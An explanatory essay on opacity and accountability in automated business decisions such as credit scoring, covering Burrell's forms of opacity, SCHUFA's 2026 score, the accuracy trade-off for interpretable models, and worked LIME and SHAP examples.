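# Black-Box AI in Business Decisions: Technical Opacity, Proprietary Secrecy and Accountability

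## What a black box is, and three reasons a system can be opaque

In the debate about automated decisions, a black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose decision logic they cannot. The decision logic is the set of rules, weights, thresholds and code that turns an input into a decision. Companies use such systems to decide who gets credit, insurance, a job interview or another week of nursing care. *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, observes that people usually know what the inputs are, since they produce most of the data themselves in their daily lives, and that they normally learn the result.

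A system may be called a black box because its computation is too complex for anyone to follow, even with full access (technical opacity), or because its owner could disclose the decision logic but chooses not to (proprietary sealing). According to ntv's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?* (2026), critics long called the credit score of SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, a "Blackbox". The word alone does not show whether they were objecting to the score's complexity or to SCHUFA's secrecy.

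In an invented example, a bank buys credit scores from an outside company and refuses loans to applicants who score below 620. An applicant with two late payments scores 612, so the bank refuses the loan. The score company is the vendor, the bank is the deployer, and the applicant is the decision subject. The decision logic has two owners, because the vendor turned the payment history into a score and the bank chose the cut-off. Explaining the refusal requires both parts.

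### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, an audit office or a single person, such as a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition has become a common starting point, and it is narrower than the frequent use of "accountability" as a synonym for openness. Bovens wrote "consequences" where others write "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish anyone but still gets people redress. The consequences need not follow, but they have to be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

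On this definition, transparency is not enough for accountability, since nobody in particular has to look at what an organisation publishes. The bank could put its whole lending policy on its website and still answer to no one. More importantly here, the bank can be accountable without being transparent to the public, as when an examiner questions it in private and has the power to fine it.

Bovens wrote his definition with European public bodies in mind. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) applies it to automated decisions in both companies and government. It adds the condition that the information must suit the forum that will use it, because a court, a regulator and a refused applicant need different information.

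### Burrell's three forms of opacity

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine "thinks"* provides the usual classification of how systems become opaque. She distinguished intentional secrecy, a lack of technical skill in the audience, and a mismatch between how machine learning works and how people reason. People often confuse these forms of opacity and so propose a remedy for one when the problem is another.

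Some systems are opaque because their owners intentionally keep them secret. Suppose the vendor's score comes from a table in which each late payment costs 30 points. The vendor could explain the applicant's result in one sentence but declines to. Owners mainly justify this secrecy by saying that the method is a valuable asset and that people would manipulate their data if they knew it. The remedy is legal or contractual. Somebody with authority orders disclosure, or the owner shows the system to an inspector who keeps it confidential, an arrangement that Philosophical Disquisitions compared to drug regulation. People can end this kind of opacity because they create it deliberately, though powerful interests stand in the way.

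Explanation software does not help against secrecy. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that explanation tools can address both the skill gap and the mismatch, but it treats secrecy as a separate problem that is often hard to solve and sometimes not worth solving. Because the owner holds the model and runs the tool, outsiders get only the explanation the owner issues and have nothing to compare it with. In 2022, for example, SCHUFA launched an online simulator that explained in seven steps how the most important factors affect creditworthiness. Its chief executive called this a milestone on the way to transparency, but the formula remained secret, as Basic Thinking (2022) pointed out. Users could learn roughly what mattered but could not check whether SCHUFA had calculated a particular score correctly.

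Opacity that comes from a lack of technical skill depends more on the reader than on the system. Most applicants would not understand a vendor's source code if they received it, so a disclosure order by itself fails. The remedy is teaching or, more realistically, an explanation from an expert witness or a specialist journalist. Disclosure can even make matters worse when an organisation deliberately presents information in an inaccessible way, which Cobbe and colleagues list as a separate type called "strategic opacity". They also question why people should have to learn to evaluate the models used to judge them, when they often have little choice about being judged. That objection seems right, and it favours giving the applicant access to an expert over teaching her to program.

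The mismatch is the hardest of Burrell's forms of opacity to remove. *Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes her description of it as lying between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". A machine-learning system adjusts a large set of numbers, its weights, until its outputs fit past cases as closely as possible. The procedure does not favour weights that mean something to a person. "High-dimensional" means that the system uses very many properties at once, and the difficulty comes from how they combine. In a points table, a late payment lowers every applicant's score by the same amount. In a complex model, its effect can depend on everything else about the applicant. With 250 inputs, there are 31,125 pairs that might interact and more than 2.5 million groups of three.

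An expert could check any single multiplication in such a model and still not understand the model as a whole. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that even people with the right training may fail because there are too many weights and connections to examine, so opacity is more than a lack of technical literacy. The training process is also hard to understand, according to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), so watching the model learn does not solve the problem.

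Publishing a neural network's code does little to make its decisions understandable. The program that trains and runs the network can be short and tidy, but the decision logic is mostly in the weights, a very long list of numbers. Publishing the weights as well gives readers the complete decision logic, but in a form they cannot follow.

Writers disagree somewhat about what does help. Philosophical Disquisitions held that the only solution was to redesign systems so that they don't rely on opaque mechanisms. Cofone is less strict in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026), arguing that engineers who cannot say why an input produced an output can still describe what data went in, how they tested the system and how often it errs. This is a fair correction, but none of that information would tell the applicant why she scored 612. To learn that, she would need a simpler model or an explanation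 method that describes the model reliably.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that a company controls how much technical opacity there is, because it chooses the type of model. If a vendor picks a deep network where a points table would have done nearly as well, the opacity is real but a poor excuse, because the vendor chose it.

Later writers have classified opacity differently. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) contrasts opacity "per se", which comes from a model's complexity, with "accidental" opacity, which includes bad interfaces, poor documentation and institutional secrecy. That grouping is awkward for questions of accountability, because secrecy is deliberate and better documentation does not fix a company's refusal to disclose information. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) draws the contrast better, treating "shallow" opacity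 as a matter of power and "standard" opacity as a matter of processing method. Cobbe and colleagues add "unwitting" opacity, where nobody hides anything but nobody thought to keep a record. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends the list to six forms for AI governance and keeps Burrell's main idea that different forms of opacity need different remedies.

### Complexity and secrecy vary independently

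A system can be complex or secret without being both. The table below has no axis for lack of skill because skill varies from reader to reader.

| | Open: the owner discloses the decision logic | Sealed: the owner withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple:** a person can follow the whole computation | SCHUFA's twelve-criteria credit score, in use since March 2026 | A vendor's one-page points table, kept confidential |
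| **Complex:** nobody can follow the whole computation | An open-weight language model that a bank runs to assess loan applications | A neural-network score that a vendor sells only as a number |

SCHUFA describes its new score, which runs from 100 to 999 points, as the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks. According to Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, a person with no payment disruptions gets 264 points for that criterion. Someone who has just settled one gets 100, rising to 135 after a year and 152 after two. SCHUFA calculates no score at all while a disruption remains unresolved. A consumer can therefore calculate that a settled disruption lowers the score by 164 points at first and by 112 two years later.

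Yet some customers still struggled to understand their scores. The German consumer federation vzbv reviewed complaints that advice centres had received between March and May 2026. Its *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) describes customers who asked about their own scores and got only general remarks. The advisers had picked out striking cases, so the complaints do not show how common the problem is. One consumer objected that the criterion "age of the oldest credit card" rewards living on credit, and could do so only because the criterion had been published.

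Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian dispute that probably comes close to the simple and sealed case. An applicant could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system was a third party's protected intellectual property. A subsidy calculation is presumably arithmetic on things like income and rent, which most tenants could follow if they saw it. SCHUFA's earlier score was sealed too, but it is harder to say how simple it was. Huertas reports that it used about 250 data attributes, while Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, reports about 100 criteria.

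The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run it. A bank using such a model could record every number it computes while processing an application and still be unable to tell from them why it produced its output. But an outsider can run the same model on the same application, change one detail and see what happens, without the developer's permission. This helps a refused applicant only if the bank also discloses its instructions to the model and its cut-off for approval.

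Systems that are both complex and secret cause the most confusion, because lifting the secrecy would only expose a model that people cannot follow. Experts need access to such a system before they can interpret it. Until they get it, the owner can tell the public that the system is too complicated to explain and tell the experts that it is proprietary. SCHUFA may also have systems of this kind. The broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, in reporting summarised by Hesse, found that the bureau keeps other models alongside its transparent score, including a separate score for mortgages, and that some of these models are more complex. SCHUFA rejects the charge that it is less transparent than it pretends, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026). The transparent score is only a twelve-item points table, so a model can be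 more complex than that and still be fairly simple, and an expert with access might follow these models without difficulty.

### Who is shut out from whom

Each company in a business chain may lack information that another holds. The vendor may hide its logic from the bank and deliver only a score of 612. Cofone and Strandburg compare decision systems to credence goods, the economists' term for products whose quality buyers struggle to judge even after using them. If a bank's loan losses rise, it cannot easily tell whether bad scores or a bad year caused them. The vendor can also lack information, because the bank knows which borrowers repaid and decides whether to tell the vendor.

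The bank may also withhold the cut-off from the applicant, or even the fact that it used an outside score. Cofone describes a harsher case in American health insurance. A UnitedHealth subsidiary used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after a hospital stay, and managers told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of its predictions. A Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the tool was introduced. The figures were in the company's own records, where neither patients nor regulators could see them, although disclosing them would not have revealed any code.

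A regulator can face both obstacles at once. The bank says, truthfully, that it does not have the model, and the vendor says that it lends money to no one. The applicant is in a similar position. In Bovens's terms, she can question the bank, but it cannot explain the 612. The vendor could explain it but has no obligation to answer her unless the law imposes one.

The parties want different information, and few of them need the entire decision logic:

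- The applicant wants to know whether the two late payments are recorded correctly, what each one cost her, and what would lift her above 620. A consumer in vzbv's collection asked for much the same, namely which factors had changed his score and how he could improve it.
- The bank wants to know whether people who score 612 really default more often than people who score 620. It also needs enough of the vendor's reasoning to answer the applicant. Huertas advises financial firms to write this into their contracts with credit bureaus, together with audit rights and prompt notice of any material change of method.
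- The regulator wants to know whether refusals fall unfairly on some groups, and whether the lender profits from a flattering model. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) gives the example of risk models that underestimate credit risk, which lets a lender operate with more borrowed money.
- The vendor wants the repayment records that only lenders hold. It would also like to see how rival scores work, and its rivals would like to see inside its own, which is the reason it usually gives for sealing it.

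## Whether a decision needs visible reasons to be trusted

The bank in the example can use its own records to work out how often borrowers with a given score fail to repay, without knowing how the vendor calculates the score. Some writers hold that if the score predicts repayment well, the bank has enough reason to rely on it. Others hold that nobody should rely on a score for a decision this important unless someone can explain why the model produced it. Part of this disagreement is about values, but much of it depends on the factual question of how much accuracy a lender or a hospital loses by choosing a model that people can understand.

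### The case for visible reasons

Critics of unexplained decisions usually start with the risk of undetected mistakes. Suppose one of the applicant's two late payments belongs to another person with the same name. If the bank uses a points table, she sees a deduction for a payment she never missed, and she complains. If she gets only the number 612, neither she nor the bank has any reason to check. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, pointed out that small errors add up quickly in a complicated score. COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, roughly 73% of the forms contain at least one error.

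Critics also argue, as *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* does, that people cannot question or challenge a decision unless they are told the rationale for it. In 2019 Apple's credit card business offered a woman one twentieth of her husband's credit limit. When she complained, the company's representatives reportedly told her that they didn't know why, that they weren't discriminating, and that "It's just the algorithm," according to INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023). She therefore had no rationale to dispute.

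Critics also worry that a deployer cannot tell a sound pattern from a spurious one. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a 2018 model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. It did very well at first but much worse on images from elsewhere. The model had learned to recognise a particular X-ray machine in an intensive care unit, which was mostly used on very sick people. A hiring tool can go wrong in a similar way. Cofone and Strandburg recall that Amazon's CV-screening tool systematically disadvantaged women.

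Decision-makers often know something that is not in the database, and Rudin points out, as the others tend not to, that an opaque score makes this knowledge hard to use. A loan officer might learn that an applicant was in hospital during the month of both late payments. With a points table, she can see that illness is not a factor in the score and decide how much to allow for it. If the score is sealed or very complex, she cannot tell how far to adjust, because the model may already have picked up the hospital stay through some other input.

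Rudin recommends using an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can follow its whole computation. The usual alternative is a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has made its decision. Rudin distrusts these explanations because they cannot match the original model everywhere; if one did, nobody would need the original. She limits her argument to high-stakes decisions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which makes the same case, notes that machine learning developed around tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, where one wrong output does very little harm.

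Businesses that run AI agents now make a related argument about outages rather than refused loans. In TechRadar's *Explainable AI is making black box models worthless in the agentic era*, an executive at the software company Digitate argues that firms could tolerate opaque automation while it followed fixed rules and did narrow jobs, but not once it acts on its own. A program that cuts computing capacity to save money may do so at peak hours, and one that suppresses minor alerts may suppress the early signs of a failure. The executive also thinks that staff hesitate to use even an accurate system if they don't understand its recommendations. Digitate sells automation software, so it stands to gain if buyers start to insist on explanations. The article calls such failures "not hypothetical" but does not name a company that suffered one.

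### The case for tested performance

People who would trust an unexplained system often point to medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and how it works is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also supported bad treatments. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, but a series of clinical trials showed that this theory was false. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although there was a theory of why each should work.

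If explanations are such a poor guide to what works, then choosing a less accurate model because people can follow it harms patients through missed diagnoses and needless tests. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports a version of this argument by Watson and colleagues, who hold that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque.

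One much-discussed case supports both sides. A neural network trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was correct for those hospitals, because they sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. Critics treat it as a dangerous blunder, but the danger lay in using the model to decide who needed intensive care, a task on which nobody had tested it. Defenders conclude that a hospital should use a model only for the exact task on which it has proved accurate. That seems right as a remedy, but it overlooks how the problem is discovered. Somebody had to notice the asthma pattern before anyone could see that the model's predictions didn't show who needed intensive care, and such patterns are easy to notice in a readable model.

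Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of why tested performance justifies belief. They call it computational reliabilism. A doctor may believe a system's result if the system is a process that produces trustworthy results most of the time. Take a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. The doctor cannot follow the calculation, but four sorts of evidence can tell her that the program is reliable:

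- Developers have compared its outputs with known solutions and with experimental data.
- They have checked whether its results reflect core features of the model or are artefacts of a bad simplification.
- The program has a track record of successes and failures in use.
- Experts have judged its results.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation tools cannot give a doctor reason to trust an opaque program, because the doctor would then need a reason to trust the tool, which may be just as opaque. This is a serious problem for post hoc explanations but not for a points table, which needs no second program to explain it. Rudin makes a similar complaint about explanation tools, so the two sides agree more than they seem to. They still disagree about whether interpretable models are good enough, and Durán and Jongsma suspect that insisting on them would defeat the purpose of having AI in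 medicine.

They do not claim that a reliable result settles what to do. Suppose a trustworthy system warns that a premature baby may develop a dangerous infection. Two doctors both believe the warning and want to keep the baby safe, but one gives antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) accept much of this in their short reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, but object that reliability declines over time. They imagine a system that correctly predicts more serious cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the system still predicts it and so overestimates how serious their cancers are. Surgeons remove tumours that would never have done any harm, and the operations look like successes. They say that only a randomised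 trial would reveal the problem. This supports better tests more than visible reasons, although someone who knew that the factory had closed could at least see the weight on the postcode in a readable model.

Their other objections are harder to meet with tests. A system that recommends a course of chemotherapy may contain a judgement about how much pain an extra year of life is worth, and the patient cannot question that judgement if she cannot see it. Many algorithms also change as they take in new data, whereas aspirin works the same way every year. And the people who build an algorithm decide how it works, while how aspirin works is a fact of nature. This last difference seems to me the most important for business decisions, because a bank can ask its vendor for a score that is easier to explain.

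Véliz and colleagues also point out an inconsistency between Durán and Jongsma's claim that their theory does not require transparency and their later claim that transparency is necessary for reliability. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma write that the most prominent worry their reviewers shared concerned the merits of reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

### The comparison with human deciders

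A loan officer's reasoning is also opaque. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. People can state reasons for their decisions, but they are often mistaken about what influenced them and are good at inventing justifications afterwards. Loan officers do not write an applicant's grooming on the form as a reason, but the article quotes a researcher who says that much of a human credit check happens in the first few seconds and that a well-groomed young applicant does better than an unshaven one.

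Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three levels of explaining behaviour to work out what sort of explanation people should expect for a machine's decisions. The physical level concerns matter and its properties, the design level concerns how the parts of a mechanism work together, and the intentional level concerns beliefs and desires. Saying that Mary stays home on a Saturday because she is saving for a house is a complete and useful explanation at the intentional level, and nobody asks about the state of her neurons. Courts and public bodies also explain their decisions at this level. So people should want a machine's decisions explained in comparable terms, with a few significant factors stated briefly, and should stop treating an account of its inner workings as the ideal.

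The article criticizes a British House of Lords committee, which recommended in 2018 that systems with a substantial effect on people's lives be held back unless they could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of their decisions. Zerilli and colleagues fear that this would keep the best tools out of the fields that would benefit most from them. They think machines may even have an advantage over people, whose prejudice is often bound up with fear and survives any amount of contrary evidence, whereas developers can fix many machine biases by collecting better data. They support a right to an explanation and object only to the form that many people want it to take.

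Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* rejects an argument with two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human deciders, and if so, demanding more transparency is a mistake. The second premise looks weaker. If loan officers explain themselves badly, perhaps banks should expect more of them too. An officer and a score also differ in practice. An applicant can tell the officer about a misattributed payment and watch her reconsider. One officer's quirks affect only her own applicants, while a vendor's score repeats the same quirk at every bank that buys it. And when a technical detail causes a machine to malfunction, an explanation in everyday terms will not help anyone repair it.

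*AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a post from the law firm Debevoise, develops the comparison with people into a more detailed proposal that separates model explainability from process explainability. The post carries a notice that it may count as attorney advertising. Model explainability describes the inner mechanisms that produced a particular output. Process explainability describes the steps that led to the decision, including which ones a person took and which ones a machine took. The firm's other categories are design, data and rationale (the factors that weighed most heavily).

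A lender that refuses a mortgage can tell the applicant that her credit score was low, her debts were high for her income, and the property was worth too little. It cannot tell her exactly how the underwriter weighed these factors or whether his pessimism about the economy played a part, and American law does not require it to. A law firm that hires a student is in the same position, because each interviewer might give a different reason for the hire. Debevoise concludes that for most decisions by generative AI, companies can already give as much explanation as people expect from a human.

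The distinction is useful because the bank can record which version of the score it used and who approved the refusal without understanding the model. But the applicant mainly wants the rationale, which depends on the model. Debevoise says in the same post that a language model asked for its reasons will almost certainly give an inaccurate answer. Yet its example of an acceptable hiring tool assumes that the machine can name the two factors that counted most. Those factors are easy to identify in a points table, but identifying them is the main difficulty with a language model.

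### Whether interpretable models cost accuracy

All of this matters much less if a deployer can have a model that is both accurate and readable. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. This is data in a table where each row is a case and each column is something a person would recognise, like income or number of late payments. She reproduces a well-known graph from DARPA, the American defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain, and points out that no data went into it.

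Rudin's own experience suggests that interpretable models can match black boxes. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, switching algorithms on a fixed dataset changed performance by 1% at most. Being able to read the models helped her team much more, because it led them to errors in the data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Interpretable models did just as well on FICO's data, and one of them won a prize. Rudin was on the team that built it, so her account is not neutral, but FICO had set up the contest on the assumption that such a model could not compete.

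Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. Let L* be the lowest error rate that any available model achieves on a dataset. Choose a small tolerance ε, say one percentage point. The *Rashomon set* is the set of all models whose error rate is at most L* + ε. Her argument then runs as follows:

1. A dataset is finite, so it cannot settle which model is best. If a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers and a model is right about 80% of them, the sampling error on that figure is about 1.3 percentage points. The lender has no good reason to prefer this model to one that scores 79.5%.
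2. Many models will therefore be about equally good, even though they make different predictions about particular people. Rudin suspects that this is common, because very different algorithms often perform alike on the same data.
3. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains some models that a simple function can approximate closely.
4. So there is probably a simple model in the set, which is both accurate and interpretable.

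The word "probably" carries a lot of weight here, and a simple model that exists may still be hard to find. One way to search is to minimise

(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules in the model).

With λ set to 0.01, the search adds a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list of rules could take longer than the age of the universe, even for a fairly small dataset. Rudin's collaborators found mathematical shortcuts that let their program solve one such problem in under a minute. The resulting list of three rules predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS.

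If many models fit past data equally well but disagree about individuals, as the second step of the argument claims, another model that the vendor could just as reasonably have chosen might have given the applicant 625. The vendor's choice of model would then be part of the explanation for her refusal.

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested the trade-off on two public datasets. They used data on 1,044 Portuguese students to predict who would fail, and data on 21,613 houses in King County, Washington, to predict which would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors would know where to look. The researchers trained three types of black box and four types of interpretable model on each dataset. They assumed that schools could tutor only a quarter of the students and assessors could visit only a quarter of the houses. So besides overall accuracy,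 they measured precision in the top quarter, the share of correct flags among the cases a model ranked highest.

| | Best black box | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Students: overall accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Students: precision in the top quarter | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Houses: overall accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Houses: precision in the top quarter | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Overall accuracy differed by less than 0.01 before rounding, but for the houses, the measure that mattered to the assessors differed by seven points. A quarter of the houses is about 5,400, so the black box would have sent assessors to about 380 more of the right ones. This difference barely showed in overall accuracy, partly because a dummy baseline model already scored 0.75. In the student results, two of the inputs included information from the year being predicted, which inflated all the models' scores.

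In the same study, Bell and colleagues also tested whether interpretable models are easier to understand. For each dataset, they recruited 168 people who worked in schools or in real estate. Each person used one black-box model and one interpretable model, and tried to guess each model's output for a particular student or house and name the input that mattered most. On average, people did about equally well with both kinds of model, and they rated the interpretable ones as more confusing. Those who saw a decision tree, a branching diagram of yes-or-no questions, tended to name the input at the top, whether or not it mattered most.

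This finding is a real problem for the view that publishing a simple model makes it understood. I would not read too much into it, however, because every participant saw a summary of which inputs mattered most overall, even for the black box. The researchers also acknowledge that some people misread the question about the most important input. Guessing an output in a ten-minute survey is also a different skill from finding a misrecorded payment, and it doesn't show what an expert could do with a week to study a decision tree.

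In most newer comparisons on tabular data, the gap is small. *XNNTab* (2025) compares three black boxes with three interpretable models on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common outcomes equal weight. On six datasets, the best interpretable model came within about 0.02 of the best black box or slightly beat it, and on the seventh it fell 0.064 behind. But on six of the seven, the best interpretable model was XNNTab itself, the method the paper introduces. XNNTab is a neural network with an added component meant to make its internal features readable, and a refused applicant, or even her lawyer, probably could not follow the whole computation. If we count only decision trees and logistic regression, which is close to a points table, the gap grows to almost 0.10 on one dataset and 0.19 on another.

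Explainable boosting machines are a stronger candidate. Such a model learns a separate curve for each input and adds the results, much like a points table with very fine steps. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that these models are competitive with leading black boxes on standard datasets, although the benchmark comes from the documentation of the software that implements them. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) describes a neural network for tabular data that shows the separate effect of each input and performs about as well as its black-box counterpart. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises an older comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks, in which black boxes were more accurate than interpretable models, but by a limited margin.

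*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and finds that those designed to keep a model small take significantly longer to train, which it calls an "interpretability tax". The vendor spends this extra time when it builds the model, whereas applicants live with the result for years. Interpretable models also face stronger competition from the latest black boxes for tabular data, which are foundation models that developers train in advance and then apply to new tables. The *XNNTab* comparison does not include one. Researchers are already trying to build interpretable versions, as in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026).

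So for the kind of data that credit bureaus hold, an interpretable model is often only slightly less accurate than a black box and occasionally much less accurate, and a company has to try one to find out. That favours the milder of two rules that Rudin proposed, which would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Her stricter rule would forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well, but people could disagree about what counts as "equally". In the housing data, the simple model was good enough for the assessors when judged by overall accuracy but not when judged by precision. People could also disagree about what counts as "interpretable", since the term has no rigorous definition, according to *No silver bullet*.

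### Why language and images are different

These results do not carry over to systems that process CVs or X-rays. A rule can refer to a column in a credit file because the column means something by itself, whereas a single pixel does not. Rudin accepts that the usual way to make a model readable, using only a few inputs, makes no sense for pixels. The Rashomon argument is also weaker here because it relies on uncertainty in the data. There is far less uncertainty in identifying whether a photograph shows a sparrow than in predicting who will repay a loan in three years, so fewer models will be nearly as good as the best.

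For images, Rudin proposes a neural network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of pictures it was trained on. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the head resembles one stored example and the throat another. These comparisons are part of the actual computation, and such networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. Still, a person can follow only the last stage, because how the network learned to judge resemblance remains opaque.

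The gap is wider for language. A language model passes text through dozens of layers with billions of parameters, and nobody has a points table that works on a cover letter or a doctor's notes. A company can sometimes use the language model only to extract facts and make the decision with a transparent method. The bank could have a model extract the applicant's income and employer from her documents, then apply a points table to those facts, which she could check against her payslips. This doesn't help when the decision depends on a judgement about the whole text, such as whether a cover letter is persuasive.

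### Reasons for predicting, repairing and contesting

Much of the dispute persists because people want reasons for different purposes. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, give the example of a partly automated car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. The driver needs to know immediately that the car has not recognised the cyclist. An engineer investigating a crash needs a detailed record of the car's whole decision process. Neither explanation would be useful to the other person. Beaudouin and colleagues add that explanations cost money to produce and store, and are worth having only when the benefits to society exceed the costs.

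Tests can be used to predict whether a system will be right next time without knowing its reasons. They may even be a better guide than reasons, as the history of mastectomy suggests. The bank can learn how well the score predicts default by comparing past scores with whether borrowers repaid. It has to test on people like its own applicants and keep testing, because the score's accuracy may change with the economy. Durán and Jongsma note that the cancer program Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in New York and in Copenhagen.

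Finding faults depends only partly on visible reasons. Testing exposed the problems with both the X-ray model and Amazon's hiring tool, which weakens the case of critics who cite them as evidence against black-box systems. But a test can show that a model does badly at a second hospital without showing why. To repair the X-ray model, somebody had to discover that it was responding to the machine used rather than to the lungs. Tests also catch only the failures that testers think to sample. If every test image had come from the original hospital, the X-ray model would still have looked excellent.

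To contest a decision, a person needs to know which facts about her went into it and what difference they made. No amount of testing provides that information. Suppose the vendor proves that its score is right about 95% of applicants. An applicant may still complain that she belongs to the other 5%, because one of the late payments attributed to her was not hers. The overall accuracy rate does not show whether her score is wrong. Zerilli and colleagues are right that she does not need the weights of a neural network, but the explanation she does need must be true of the model that scored her.

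A person who makes the final decision can supply some of the missing reasons. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the arguments in medicine, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act alone, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. A doctor who treats the output as one piece of evidence among several can give her own reasons for what she does, but only if she is free to disagree with the output. UnitedHealth's subsidiary gave its staff almost no freedom to depart from nH Predict's estimate, so they had very little else to tell a patient.

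## Whether an explanation shows how the system decided

Software can produce a list of reasons for any decision, whether or not those reasons played a part in it. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what produced the output. A points table is faithful because the deductions the applicant sees are the calculation. A complex model needs a separate explanation. To get one, a company can probe the model from outside with a post hoc method, read the text that a language model writes before it answers, or examine the numbers inside the network.

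### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME and SHAP are the best-known post hoc methods. Both measure how the output changes when the inputs change, so they can be used without knowing how the model works.

Ribeiro and Singh (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which replaces the model with a much simpler one that only has to be right near a single case. For the refused applicant it would work like this:

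1. Make many altered copies of her record, with a different number of late payments, a different income and so on.
2. Get the vendor's model to score every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble her.
4. Fit a simple formula to those scores, in which each input adds or subtracts a fixed amount.
5. Report the inputs with the largest amounts as the reasons for her score.

Suppose that the vendor's model would give her the following scores if only her number of late payments changed.

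| Late payments | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 690 | 624 | 612 | 606 | 602 |

If LIME uses only the cases with one to three late payments and weights them equally, the best straight line falls by 9 points per late payment. If it uses all five cases, the line falls by 19.4 points. Both figures are correct for the cases they cover. The first predicts the score well if the bureau deletes one late payment (621, against the model's 624), but badly if it deletes both (630, against 690). The applicant sees only one figure and cannot tell how wide a neighbourhood produced it. LIME also picks its altered copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that this sampling makes the explanation uncertain.

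Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP divides a score among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players who earned it together. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes the payout as the difference between the prediction for a given person and the average prediction. To keep the arithmetic short, the example here uses only two inputs and compares the applicant with one reference customer instead of an average.

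| | Low card balance | Card near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| **No late payments** | 700 (reference customer) | 690 |
| **Two late payments** | 660 | 612 (applicant) |

SHAP has to share out the 88 points between 700 and 612. It adds the applicant's features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results:

- If the late payments come first, they cost 40 points (700 to 660), and the card balance then costs 48.
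- If the card balance comes first, it costs 10 points (700 to 690), and the late payments then cost 78.
- The late payments therefore get (40 + 78) / 2 = 59 points and the card balance gets (10 + 48) / 2 = 29. Together they make 88.

The order matters only because this model deducts more for the combination than the total it would deduct for each feature alone. In a points table, each feature lowers the score by the same amount whichever comes first, and SHAP would return the deductions printed in the table. SHAP is therefore least ambiguous for models that can be read without it.

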